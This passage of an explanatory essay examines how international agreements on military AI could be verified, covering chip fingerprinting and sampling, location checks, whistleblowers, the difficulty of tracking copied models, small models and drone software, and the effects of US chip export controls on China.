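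Inspectors could also check how the chips have been used. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and require the owner to account for each fingerprint with a training record that they could partly rerun. If the owner of 100,000 declared chips secretly trains a model on 5,000 of them, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of the 5,000 with a probability of 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 percent. A sample of that size is practical to inspect, but it would not detect the use of chips that the owner never declared.

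Armed forces would object that inspectors might learn secrets, such as targets, intelligence sources or the weights of a model. This objection is serious but not unique to AI. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Such access is fragile, however. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

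Better devices might reduce the need for intrusive visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The methods deliberately overlap so that a state that defeated one would still have to get past the others.

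A server in a known place could check a chip's location, for example, by timing its reply to a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A monitoring device on the network could also record encrypted samples of the data passing between chips, and inspectors could later rerun a few of them in a secure room to see whether they matched the declared work.

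Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these tools, and that the tools need protection against abuse. Military use would test them especially hard, because a defence laboratory would physically hold the chips and have plenty of time to tamper with them. Each side would also suspect the other's devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any, but a treaty would need both countries to inspect the monitoring device's design, and perhaps to build the device together.

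A state may find people harder to control than chips. A training run that lasts most of a year involves engineers, electricians, suppliers and managers, any of whom could report it to a foreign government or an international body. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and international inspectors later visited it. An AI agreement could require its members to protect employees who report breaches and to offer asylum to those who have to flee. The penalties for talking about a classified programme are severe, so informants would be most useful for giving inspectors leads to follow.

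Some strategists doubt that rivals will agree to such limits and expect deterrence to restrain them instead. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. But the rivals would still need to know what a data centre was being used for. If they mistook a commercial service for a military training run, they might start the conflict that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

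### Copied models, small models and weapons software

Nearly all these methods depend on the scale of a large training run. Once the run ends, most of the equipment that made it detectable is no longer needed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that a soldier could carry into a base in a pocket, and one server with eight Blackwell chips could run it. Inspectors who had monitored the whole run could therefore still lose track of the model.

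Small models can escape notice from the start. A military laboratory might use 10^21 operations, a millionth of the amount in the larger example, to train a model to recognise vehicles. Eight H100 chips would finish the training in less than four days and draw about 11 kilowatts.

| What a state might conceal | Equipment | Power | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^27 operations | 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 290 days | 80 to 140 megawatts | Chip purchases, buildings, power lines and many staff |
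| Running a copy of the finished model | One server with eight chips | About 15 kilowatts | Very little |
| Training a small model with 10^21 operations | Eight chips for less than four days | About 11 kilowatts | Very little |
| Changing a drone's targeting software | A laptop | Negligible | Nothing until the drone is used |

One way to cover smaller models is to lower the limit drastically. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, proposes prohibiting training above 10^24 operations and requiring owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a single hidden cluster would pose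 little danger. But inspectors would have to track equipment that fits in a couple of server racks, in every country, including on military bases. The 10^21-operation vehicle model could still be trained on eight unmonitored chips.

Weapons software is the hardest to check. An inspector could examine a drone and confirm that it requires an operator's approval before every attack, but a technician could remove that step with an update the next day. Fujimoto and Benz add that inspectors can't confirm compliance by looking inside the model. Researchers are developing methods to translate the workings of neural networks into concepts people understand, but these methods do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

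An agreement negotiated in Geneva would therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as drone recordings, interviews with the drone's operators, or the pattern of attacks. Most of this evidence becomes available after someone has died, and the government that holds it may refuse to release it. States could still agree on rules they cannot fully verify, as they did for biological weapons. But they would need to expect little advantage from cheating, which is hard to believe about a weapon that may react faster than any human operator.

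### What chip export controls have done

The United States has used export controls to limit its rivals' computing power without their consent. In October 2022 it restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, citing military uses among its reasons, and it tightened the rules a year later. Export controls work only as well as the exporting country and its partners can enforce them.

American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips that *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) identified in public Chinese military purchase records from 2020. US export controls did not end these purchases. Reuters found in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, state laboratories and universities had continued to buy restricted Nvidia chips in small numbers from little-known suppliers. The Harbin Institute of Technology, already under US sanctions for its military links, bought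 six A100 chips in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model.

Six chips would take far too long to train a frontier model, but they are enough for many military tasks. The controls have mattered more to companies that need tens of thousands of chips. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls also affect the military indirectly, since armies use commercial models. In October 2025 Reuters counted a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. If the controls weakened DeepSeek's models, they presumably also weakened the military software that uses them, but nobody can observe the model that DeepSeek would have trained with more chips.

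The controls work poorly for small systems. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone, which can search for targets on its own, carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. The module is smaller than a bank card, draws a few tens of watts and has many civilian uses in robots and cameras. Sanctions already prohibited its sale to Russia, but a smuggler can fit hundreds of them in a suitcase.

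American policy has also changed direction. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H100. Buyers had to show that they would not use the chips for military purposes. That condition can keep the chips out of army data centres, but it does much less to keep the army from using models trained on them. A civilian company can lawfully train a model on the chips and publish the weights, which the army can then download.
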